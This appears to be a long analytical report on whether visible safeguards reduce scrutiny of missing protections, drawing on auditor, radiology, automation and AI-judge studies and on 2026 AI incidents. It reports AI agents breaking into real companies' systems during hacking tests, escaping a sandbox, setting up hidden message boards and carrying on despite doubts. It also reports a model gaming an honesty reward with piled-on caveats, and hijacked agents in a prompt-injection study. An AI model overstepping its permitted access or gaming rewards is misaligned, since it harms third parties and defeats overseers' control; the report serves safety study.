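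A reviewer's confidence isn't a reliable sign that nothing is missing. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the ranges contained it.

### Auditors who work from a checklist

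Auditors use checklists to avoid overlooking things, but in several experiments auditors with a checklist did worse than those without one. Wood's *Impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect when assessing fraud* summarises an early example by Pincus (1989), who gave some auditors a questionnaire about "red flags", or possible signs of fraud. The questionnaire made no significant difference in a case without fraud, but in a case with fraud, the auditors who used it thought fraud was *less* likely than the others did.

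Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that had led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some received a standard risk checklist, and they rated the risk lower than those without one. Separately, some received a standard audit programme, which lists procedures to carry out. They planned less effective procedures than those who started from scratch, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved.

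It isn't clear why a list would do this. Pincus suggested that the auditors without the questionnaire may have considered more of the relevant facts. They may also have focused on the bad signs, while those with the questionnaire gave equal attention to good, neutral and bad ones.

Wood also tested for dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones. For example, which days a company offers as paid holidays has nothing to do with fraud. But an auditor may compare the company with a mental picture of a typical fraudulent firm, notice that the holidays aren't part of it, and wrongly count them as a sign of honesty. Wood expected a list of red flags to make this error worse, because the list is a written version of the same picture.

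In the experiment, 140 senior auditors from the Big Four accounting firms assessed a fictitious publisher of college textbooks. Irrelevant facts lowered the fraud assessments of auditors who had a list of red flags more than those of auditors who didn't. "Senior" is a fairly junior rank here, and these auditors had 38 months of experience on average. Wood cites earlier research in which irrelevant facts diluted the judgments of seniors but not those of the partners and experienced managers who review their work.

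The documentation of the retailer's support agent will also contain many irrelevant facts, such as the languages it supports. A reviewer who compares each fact with a list of known dangers may feel slightly safer after each one that doesn't match. But a checklist is the reviewer's tool, not a safeguard in the system under review. The auditors also had to judge how likely fraud was, which is different from finding a missing control. A checklist that included what the agent's credential can read would lead the reviewer directly to the problem.

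*Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* (Payne and Ramsay, 2005) comes closer to testing the effect of reassurance. Auditors who had received a low assessment of fraud risk during planning were less sceptical later in the audit than auditors who had received no assessment, while those who had received a moderate or high assessment were more sceptical. Less experienced staff were more sceptical than seniors.

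Something similar might happen if the retailer's register lists the leak of customer data as "mitigated by message filter". Some of the drop in scepticism may be reasonable, since an earlier assessment is evidence about the client. Payne and Ramsay measured scepticism by how truthful the auditors thought the client was, so the result doesn't show that reassured auditors missed anything.

### What a first finding does to a search

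In the forest-photograph experiment described earlier, both laypeople and radiologists missed more of the hard faces when the picture also contained an easy one. With real medical images, radiologists sometimes miss an abnormality even when they do look.

For *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and colleagues asked 20 radiologists to read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated nodule added and once without. They report that adding the nodule made the radiologists no worse at telling X-rays with other abnormalities from X-rays without them, and that the radiologists spent about as long looking. But the radiologists were more reluctant to report the other abnormalities when the nodule was present. Older experiments with X-ray film had found a loss of accuracy.

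A red team that has got past the retailer's filter might likewise see the credential's permissions but leave them out of the report as a minor detail. The security chief would then get the same report as if nobody had opened the permissions page, although failing to check the permissions and dismissing them call for different solutions.

Radiology still offers only an indirect comparison with a visible safeguard. The nodule the radiologist has found is a problem, whereas a working filter is a protection. The second abnormality is also visible in the image, but nothing visible shows that a limit is missing.

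### Relying on an automated monitor

Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check an automated system too little because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. But they caught nearly all the failures when monitoring the engines was their only task.

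That last result is more encouraging for an auditor who can spend a week on one deployment than for one who has to review ten. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't get rid of it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid that told them when something needed their attention. All the students could see gauges that were always right. Those with the aid missed about four in ten of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed almost none.

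Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect among professionals who read mammograms for signs of cancer. The researchers chose many mammograms on which a computer program that marks suspicious areas had failed to mark the cancer. Readers who used the program caught roughly half as many of these cancers as a separate group who read the same mammograms without it.

These two experiments are good evidence that an imperfect safeguard can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen. In both, however, people relied on the aid for the job it was supposed to do. The retailer's filter isn't supposed to control what the database returns, so a reviewer has no reason to rely on it when judging the credential. They might do so anyway if they think of both the filter and the credential as "protecting customer data."

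### When only some items carry a warning

A safeguard that marks some things as dangerous can also make unmarked things look safe. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 people true and false news headlines. Some participants saw warnings on some of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. Compared with people who saw no warnings, these participants believed the marked headlines somewhat less but found the unmarked false headlines more accurate.

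In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, they would consider sharing 36.2% of the unmarked false ones. That figure fell to 26.9% when some true headlines also carried a label saying that fact-checkers had verified them. People could then no longer take a missing warning to mean that a headline had been checked and found true, because verified headlines had their own label.

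Pennycook and colleagues also showed that a rational person could reach the same conclusion. If fact-checkers check many headlines and mark the false ones, an unmarked headline is more likely to be true. The mistake is overestimating how many headlines they check. A reviewer who overestimates how often filters and boundaries occur together makes a similar mistake.

The effect has not appeared in every study. Clayton and colleagues tested similar labels in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020) and found no evidence that they made unlabelled false headlines more believable. The effect in the first experiment was also so small that measuring it took thousands of participants.

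If it does carry over to AI reviews, it is most likely to appear in reports that flag some problems. If an auditor marks the retailer's filter as weak and doesn't mention the credential, the security chief may assume that the auditor checked the credential and found it acceptable, when nobody had checked it.

### People working with a hijacked agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report the experiment with the most similar technology in *Are You Sure?*. They built a test platform, HAT-Lab, on which 303 people each used AI agents for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email. The participants did not know that an attack had compromised every agent. In the hiring task, for example, hidden instructions in a CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates.

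Everyone received one of three warnings. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw a small icon and reminder next to each of the agent's replies. When the agent produced something suspicious, the rest got a pop-up that they had to acknowledge before continuing.

| Warning | Noticed anything unusual, all users | IT and coding professionals | Other users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
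| Reminder beside each reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Pop-up that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 24% of people shown the disclaimer noticed it, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The pop-up worked best when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, 50% of people shown the pop-up noticed something, compared with 9.8% of those shown the disclaimer. In a travel-booking task, which took more effort to check, the figures were 15% and 7.9%.

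Many people who missed the attack said afterwards that they trusted AI agents more than before, and this was more common among those who saw the reminders or pop-ups. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". The pop-up helped some people notice the attack, but it seems to have reassured others who missed it.

Li and colleagues had no group without a warning, so their experiment can't show whether the warnings caused this trust, or whether a disclaimer makes people less careful than they would be without one. The agents appeared to do their work well, which might have raised trust anyway. The experiment does show that an interruption at the right moment helps more than a notice at the start, but the pop-up also showed people where to look, which a filter doesn't do for a missing control.

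Li and colleagues also report the group sizes inconsistently, as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The gap between 8.6% and 25% is unlikely to be due to chance with either set. But group sizes of 183, 60 and 60 would be strange if they had assigned people to the three warnings at random with equal chances.

Li and colleagues argue that technical expertise can make people more vulnerable, because experts judge the quality of the agent's work and take the process behind it for granted. The IT professionals did notice less in all three groups, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence on education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.64% of cases, compared with 10.68% for everyone else, though other differences, such as the tasks they were given, might explain the gap.

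All of these people were users, and the instructions encouraged them to concentrate on their task. An auditor's task is to find what is wrong, so a professional reviewer would probably miss less than these users did. The low figures are more relevant to a safeguard that depends on a user noticing that the agent has done something wrong.

### What the researchers varied

Many of these studies show that people miss things, but few compare people who have a safeguard with people who don't.

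| Study | What differed between the groups | Was it a safeguard? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slovic and colleagues | Which causes were on the list | No, a list | People gave too little weight to the missing causes |
| Asare and Wright | A risk checklist or none | No, the auditor's own tool | Auditors with the checklist rated a real fraud as less risky |
| Payne and Ramsay | A low risk assessment or none | No, a reassuring record | Auditors became less sceptical |
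| Berbaum and colleagues | An added nodule or none | No, a first finding | Radiologists reported other abnormalities less readily |
| Skitka and colleagues | An automated aid or none | Yes | Students missed events that the aid had missed |
| Alberdi and colleagues | A program that marks cancers or none | Yes | Readers missed cancers that the program had missed |
| Pennycook and colleagues | Warnings on some headlines or none | Yes | People believed unmarked false headlines more |
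| Li and colleagues | One of three warnings | Yes, but everyone had one | Interruptions helped most |

The studies of aids and warnings make it plausible that a visible safeguard can reduce attention to what it misses. In all of them, though, people missed something that the safeguard could have caught, either a cancer that the program should have marked or a headline that a fact-checker could have disputed. None tested whether a safeguard in one place stops people from noticing that another place has none. In the fault-tree and checklist studies, people did overlook whole categories of risk, but they were misled by a list rather than a safeguard.

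The argument about the retailer's filter depends on both effects occurring together. The filter has to draw the reviewer's attention to some risks and away from others, as a list does, and also reassure the reviewer about risks it doesn't address. That is a reasonable guess, but good evidence for each effect separately doesn't show that they occur together. A skilled reviewer who always checks permissions first might show neither effect.

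### A trial that could settle the question

The decisive experiment would randomly assign each professional reviewer to a version of the retailer's support agent with or without the keyword filter. The agent would have its broad credential in both versions. All reviewers would work on the neutral terms described earlier, with an instruction such as "report anything that could harm customers", and wouldn't know how the versions differed.

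Comparing two versions would show whether the filter matters but not why. A reviewer might miss the credential only because the filter is one more thing to examine in the same amount of time. Some reviewers should therefore get a third version with an extra feature unrelated to safety, such as a language menu.

| Version of the agent | What a comparison would show |
| --- | --- |
| No filter | How many reviewers find the credential without a filter |
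| A language menu that takes as long to examine as the filter | Whether any extra feature uses up reviewers' time |
| A weak filter that works as described | Compared with the menu: whether it matters that the feature is a safeguard |
| The same filter with an obvious fault | Compared with the working filter: whether a first finding ends the search |
| No filter, but a document that lists the leak as "mitigated" | Whether a written record is enough to reassure reviewers |

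The main result would be the share of reviewers in each group who report the credential as a problem. The researchers should also record whether each reviewer opens the permissions page. If fewer reviewers open it when there is a filter, the filter reduces how much they search. If just as many open it but fewer report the credential, they are behaving like Berbaum's radiologists. Each reviewer should also estimate how likely it is that a serious problem remains, since a group that finds fewer problems but feels more confident has false assurance.

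The researchers should decide in advance how large a drop would matter. The table uses the earlier example, in which reviewers find the credential in 60 of 100 deployments without a filter. It shows how far that share can fall before the filter does more harm than good, and how many reviewers each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large.

| Share of leaks the filter stops | Share of reviewers finding the credential at break-even | Reviewers needed per group |
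| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 42.9% | 130 |
| 20% | 50.0% | 385 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 1,935 |

A trial with 130 reviewers per group could therefore show whether a fairly good filter distracts people so badly that customers would be better off without it. It could easily miss a drop of five percentage points, enough to make the weakest filter in the table harmful. Recruiting nearly 2,000 professional auditors per group is unrealistic, although AI models could review the same material in those numbers. With human reviewers, researchers would have to run a smaller trial and report the range of effects that fit the data, rather than treat a non-significant result as proof that the filter is harmless.

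## Do AI reviewers miss the same gaps?

An experiment with 2,000 professional auditors per group is not feasible, but AI models already review work on a far larger scale. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites GitHub's own figure of 60 million code reviews by its Copilot assistant.

A judge model receives material and grading instructions, and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A model that reviews code receives a proposed change, often with access to the rest of the project, and comments on it. Companies also use models to go through records that are too long for people to read. Anthropic used an earlier model to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview and rate each summary for worrying behaviour, according to the system card, a report on the model's testing. Researchers then read the summaries. A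 judge model also scored 2,300 test sessions on several dozen measures, including whether the tested model had left out important facts.

An AI reviewer told to test the message filter may do that well but never mention what the retailer's broad credential can read, because nobody asked about it. A reviewer asked whether customer data is safe could also miss the credential, because the risk register lists the leak as "mitigated by message filter" and the reviewer accepts that entry.

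### When nobody asks

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested what models leave out when they have a narrow task. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of medical scans, each mentioning a nodule (a small lump in the lung) and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the four models tested mentioned the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the danger in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the danger.

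In that last result, the models were simply following instructions. The work-up is more informative, because its instruction left models free to add that the patient had a collapsed lung. The models also completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so anyone who graded only the assigned task would have rated them highly.

Shin then gave 24 of the scenarios to three more powerful models. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger under either narrow instruction, although it produced few usable answers to the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when told that any mention would count as a failure.

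This is a small study by one person, with language models judging the answers, but the retailer's case has the same structure. A settings file lists the credential's permissions, and a model testing the filter could read that file and leave the permissions out of its report. The real case may be harder, though, because Shin's descriptions stated the danger outright, while a settings file doesn't include a note that a support agent has no need to read every customer's record.

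A second reviewer with a broader question helped a great deal. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's nodule reports and asked it to look for omissions. Claude found the danger in all 24 cases that contained it and raised a false alert in 3 of the 24 cases without it.

A broad question works less well when the reviewer has more to read. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for bugs in 20 software projects and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. Agents that audited a whole project in one session found less than 1% of those bugs. Dividing the projects into 740 smaller reviews raised the share roughly tenfold. In the retailer's case, an AI reviewer told to "report anything that could harm customers" might miss a gap that it would find in a separate review of the database.

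### Apologies and disclaimers

Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a model judging safety may learn to treat an apology as a sign of it. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judge models pairs of answers that were identical except for an added apology. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic answer safer. In more realistic comparisons between two models' answers, the apology shifted the results by at most 15 percentage points. Larger judges weren't consistently less affected by the apology, and one model, Command R, rated apologetic answers less safe.

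More recent judges mostly do better. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added text to 600 replies but left their original wording unchanged. Disclaimers and similar commentary reversed about 2% of correct verdicts by the two most susceptible judges, and 0.6% or less by the other language models. False claims about the reply had more effect. When a harmful reply began by claiming to refuse, GPT-4o mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling GPT-4o mini to grade only the content cut its figure to 1.7%.

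The disclaimer under the retailer's chat box is only a warning that the assistant can make mistakes, so on this evidence it would hardly affect a good judge. The risk register entry is more worrying because it contains a claim about the risk itself.

Even a small bias in a judge can matter if its scores are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each attempt at a task, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of this training for Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by "piling on disclaimers or caveats". Anthropic returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training tasks.

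A useful caveat identifies the doubtful part of an answer. Suppose a crude grader gives one point for every caveat. An answer with one caveat about its only real weakness earns one point, while an answer with five stock warnings earns five, so training favours the stock warnings. A customer who scored suppliers by counting their safeguards would create the same incentive. The retailer would get three points for its filter, disclaimer and monitor, and only one for narrowing the credential.

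### Code that someone has called safe

Several studies tested whether a favourable description makes models overlook flaws in code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 497 files, about half with a known security flaw and half with the flaw repaired. When the instructions said the code had no such flaw, GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. The rate fell by between 16 and 60 percentage points for four other models, and by 6.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

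These drops are less serious than they look, because GPT-4o mini had also flagged 96.8% of the *repaired* files under neutral instructions. It went from labeling nearly every file vulnerable to labeling nearly every file safe, and barely distinguished vulnerable files from repaired ones in either case.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eight models. Details such as the code author's reputation or an earlier "safe" verdict changed how readily the models flagged code, but not how well they separated flawed code from sound code. Some models reacted the other way. GPT 5.2, for example, found more flaws in code that an earlier analysis had supposedly marked safe than in code it had supposedly marked vulnerable. The wording of the task had the largest effect. In C and C++ code, models found about 20 percentage points more of the flaws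 when asked to identify violations of security guidelines than when asked to verify compliance, though they also raised more false alarms. In an audit, asking a model to confirm that access controls are adequate may therefore produce a more reassuring answer than asking it what is missing.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) report the experiment closest to the retailer's case. They showed models C and C++ functions together with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, and others falsely described an existing check as missing. Liu and Gao compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same lines of code.

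False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for DeepSeek's chat model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models in a follow-up. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. A model told that a check is missing looks for it and often finds it, whereas a claim that the check is present "ends the search".

Another possible explanation is that it is harder to show that a check is absent than to find one that exists. So Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek's chat model to verify each claim in a separate step.

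| False claim in the notes | Answers that disputed it during an ordinary audit | Claims the model refuted when asked to verify them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A missing check is present | 28% | 76% |
| An existing check is missing | 80% | 79% |

The model could refute most of the false assurances, but it usually didn't try to during the audit. Part of the gap may still be because false assurances were harder to refute. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 pairs but every false assurance in only 36.

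This makes it harder to distinguish a model that wasn't asked about a flaw from one that was swayed by a claim. The audit asked about flaws in general, and the assurance led the model to skip a specific question that it could mostly have answered. Telling the model in the same prompt to treat assurances as unverified seemed to work at first, but the result didn't hold up on new code. A separate verification step did better, raising the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54% to 66% on unseen code with false assurances. For Alibaba's Qwen Plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

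Not every study finds that reassurance works. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes Scott Thornton's study of eight models, in which code comments arguing that the code was safe had no significant overall effect, although they led to 28 individual misses. The size of the effect Liu and Gao found also varied between code samples.

Their false assurances are more like an incorrect entry in the retailer's risk register than like the filter, which works as described. None of these experiments measured how often models missed a gap elsewhere after seeing a working safeguard. A small pilot by Liu and Gao comes a little closer. The DeepSeek model judged 10 of 30 pairs of functions correctly without notes, but only 5 or 6 when it received true notes as a checklist. After working through the list, it called more functions safe. The auditors who rated a real fraud as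 less risky when they had a checklist made a similar mistake.

### Do newer models do better?

There is stronger evidence that models miss gaps because nobody asked about them than because a false claim swayed them. A narrow task lowered GPT-4o's performance at reading scans by 92 percentage points, while false assurances lowered performance at auditing code by at most 19 points compared with true notes about the same code. This is only a rough comparison because the tasks differ, but asking explicitly about the missing item recovered much of the loss in both.

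Newer models are better in some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted a favourable description far better than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Opus 4.8 was the only model that reliably went beyond Shin's narrow task. But GPT-5 left out as much as GPT-4o. In Liu and Gao's study, Kimi K3 lost 19 points to false assurances, while the older Kimi K2.6 lost almost nothing, mainly because it called nearly every function vulnerable anyway. A model's training seems to matter at least as much as its age. The newest models in these experiments date from the summer of 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

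### Would a person catch what the model misses?

Yang and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers on 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. One human reviewer objected that an instruction file let an agent run any file-display command, so the agent might read a file containing passwords. This is the same kind of mistake as the one with the retailer's credential.

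| Subject of the comment | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Security | 1.6% | 1.8% |

People commented on missing content far more often than AI reviewers did, but both rarely raised security, at about the same rate. When a person and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the person caught something the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases. The AI may also have caught things the person missed, which this figure doesn't count.

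Yang and colleagues then had three AI products review 446 of the changes. The products raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. But they don't seem to have been especially weak at spotting missing content. OpenCode, the best of the three, raised 4.2% of people's concerns about missing content and 3.9% of all their concerns.

Paina and colleagues also found that people and models find different kinds of bugs. Their best agent found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, but about 85% of the agents' findings were real bugs. Cases where a program had no code for a type of input it should accept made up a smaller share of the agents' findings than of human fixes (7.7% against 18.0%). Failures to reset something made up a larger share (4.9% against 2.3%), so models don't miss everything that is absent.

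The agents also tended to find and miss the same bugs. When all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found a bug that maintainers later fixed, other models found it 87% of the time, compared with only 5% when none of the nine did. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to miss much of what the first missed, and a person is likely to add more. This also limits what AI reviewers could show in the trial with a planted credential. Two thousand runs of one model would measure that model's habits very precisely but provide little evidence about human auditors.

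The human reviewer also has to look for problems independently. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected their attention and helped them find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found. People can also overrule a model that is right. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

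## Did visible safeguards hide the gaps in recent AI incidents?

Experiments can show how many reviewers find a planted flaw, but not why a particular company left a real gap open. The best evidence for that is what companies publish after something goes wrong. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of how their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Four questions help in reading such accounts. What safeguard could people see? Which boundary was missing or broken? Is there evidence that anyone relied on the visible safeguard when they decided not to look further? And what else could explain why nobody closed the gap?

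The question about reliance matters most and is the hardest to answer. If the retailer's security chief had written in an email that nobody needed to check the database because the filter protected customer data, that would show that a visible safeguard suppressed scrutiny. Without such evidence, a leak at a company with a filter is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. If a tester had reported the credential and a manager had postponed the repair, the evidence would suggest a different explanation.

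### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to retrieve a secret, called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises that went wrong.

According to Anthropic, the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Neither company learned until late July 2026 that the test machines were online. By then, Claude Opus 4.7 had broken into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and had accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model had broken into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

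The most visible reassurance was the sentence in the prompt telling the models that they had no internet access. It resembled the entry in the retailer's risk register, a written claim that someone had dealt with the risk. It wasn't a safeguard, because it didn't block anything. But Anthropic wrote the prompt for the models, and there is no evidence that a human reviewer took it as proof that the machines were offline.

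Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied on the configuration of the test environment, which was the boundary that was missing. This false assurance does not seem to have come from a partial safeguard. People who believe they already have the strong control have little reason to look for it.

Checking could have revealed the open connection. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs live and reading transcripts more thoroughly. Its accounts suggest why this didn't happen. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and when two companies share a task, each can easily assume the other has checked. The exercises also looked harmless because everything in them was supposed to be fictional.

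Another possible reason fits the argument about visible safeguards better. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. An employee who had watched this work might well have assumed that it covered the hacking tests. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone did, though, and a simpler explanation is that the tests ran in another company's environment, which the security team may not have considered its responsibility.

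Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it later reviewed, so a sample could easily have missed all six. If reviewers choose a share *s* of the runs at random, their chance of including at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶.

| Share of runs reviewed | Chance of including at least one of the six |
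| --- | --- |
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 82% |
| 50% | 98% |

Anthropic doesn't give the size of its samples, and a reviewer would also have had to recognise the break-in. But someone looking for a working internet connection could probably have noticed one in many more than six transcripts.

Anthropic later tested some of its safeguards on the transcripts and confirmed that a public model's classifiers would have blocked all three attacks. Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, designed mainly to catch sabotage, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. If that monitor had been running, and Anthropic had cited it as a reason not to check the connection, the case would have closely resembled that of the retailer's filter. The evidence suggests instead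 that the connection was left open because of a false belief that neither company tested.

### The incident that the first review missed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified the three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's machine. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

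Anthropic included 141,006 runs, but that number doesn't show how many relevant runs were missing. The control records that Toyoda and colleagues examined could also look complete without showing what was missing.

The July review doesn't seem to have made Anthropic stop looking. It found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic discovered the gap while preparing for an outside investigation, which gives some support to the view that the terms of a review determine much of what it finds.

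The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the same partner built the tests in all four incidents, and calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. A shared supplier would explain why the mistake recurred, whether or not anything had distracted the people responsible.

### What the models did with a false claim

Anthropic has also changed its account of the models' behaviour. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models behave as their developers intend. The models had been told they were offline, so mistaking real systems for part of a simulation was arguably reasonable. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

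This is relevant to visible safeguards because the models had been falsely told that a boundary was in place. In Liu and Gao's experiments, false claims that a safety check was present often kept models from noticing that it was missing. Mythos 5 overlooked much of the evidence that it was dealing with real systems. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised this in its written reasoning in about 1% of cases.

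But the false claim can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 often carried on even when it expressed doubt about the claim. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan and added clearer signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that the internet was or might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It reliably gave up its original route only after reading an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet.

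Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. Adding a notice that forbade access reduced the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's systems from 69% to 23%. These experiments cover only a few moments, and Anthropic warns that edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original conditions.

In its first account, Anthropic trusted the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation too much, treating them as good evidence of what the models believed. It now says it should have avoided such strong claims, and attributes them partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. These visible, reassuring statements led people to misjudge the models' behaviour, but they did not hide the missing boundary, which was already known.

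The training of Mythos 5 is a clearer example of reliance. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible to complete legitimately, and the model earned a reward on those only if it accepted failure. Employees found the other version, which skipped the tasks, much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs, so the company chose it.

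Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Its alignment tests had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no permitted solution. People at Anthropic therefore relied on a visible but partial safeguard, the tests, which didn't cover the danger. But they might have chosen the more usable version even without any tests, and the omitted tasks were a type of training, which doesn't enforce a limit either. The episode is good evidence of false assurance, but it doesn't show that a safeguard stopped anyone from looking for a boundary.

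### OpenAI's monitors

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking hacking tests. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had confined the agents to a sandbox it had tested, but they found previously unknown flaws in a service connected to the sandbox.

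OpenAI also used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These covered many training runs for its most advanced models and a large majority of the work that coding agents did inside the company, but not the hacking tests. If a reviewer had asked whether OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning, the company could have truthfully said yes, much as Equifax could have pointed to its traffic inspector.

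OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because during its investigation OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how well the monitors detect this kind of behaviour. Even so, the gap in monitoring coverage was damaging.

The reason for the gap is less clear. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking so that it could measure what the models could do, but that doesn't explain the missing monitors, because a monitor that only watches and raises alerts wouldn't have affected the results. In its technical report, OpenAI says its monitoring had historically concentrated on coding rather than research work. It doesn't say whether anyone had noticed that monitoring didn't cover the tests, or had thought the existing monitors were enough. Visible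 safeguards may therefore have reduced scrutiny of the gap, but this evidence doesn't show that they did.

### The July repair

OpenAI also had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of this didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
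| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to a shared service | They revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | They ran them with the repairs in place |
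| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | They didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | They didn't notice |
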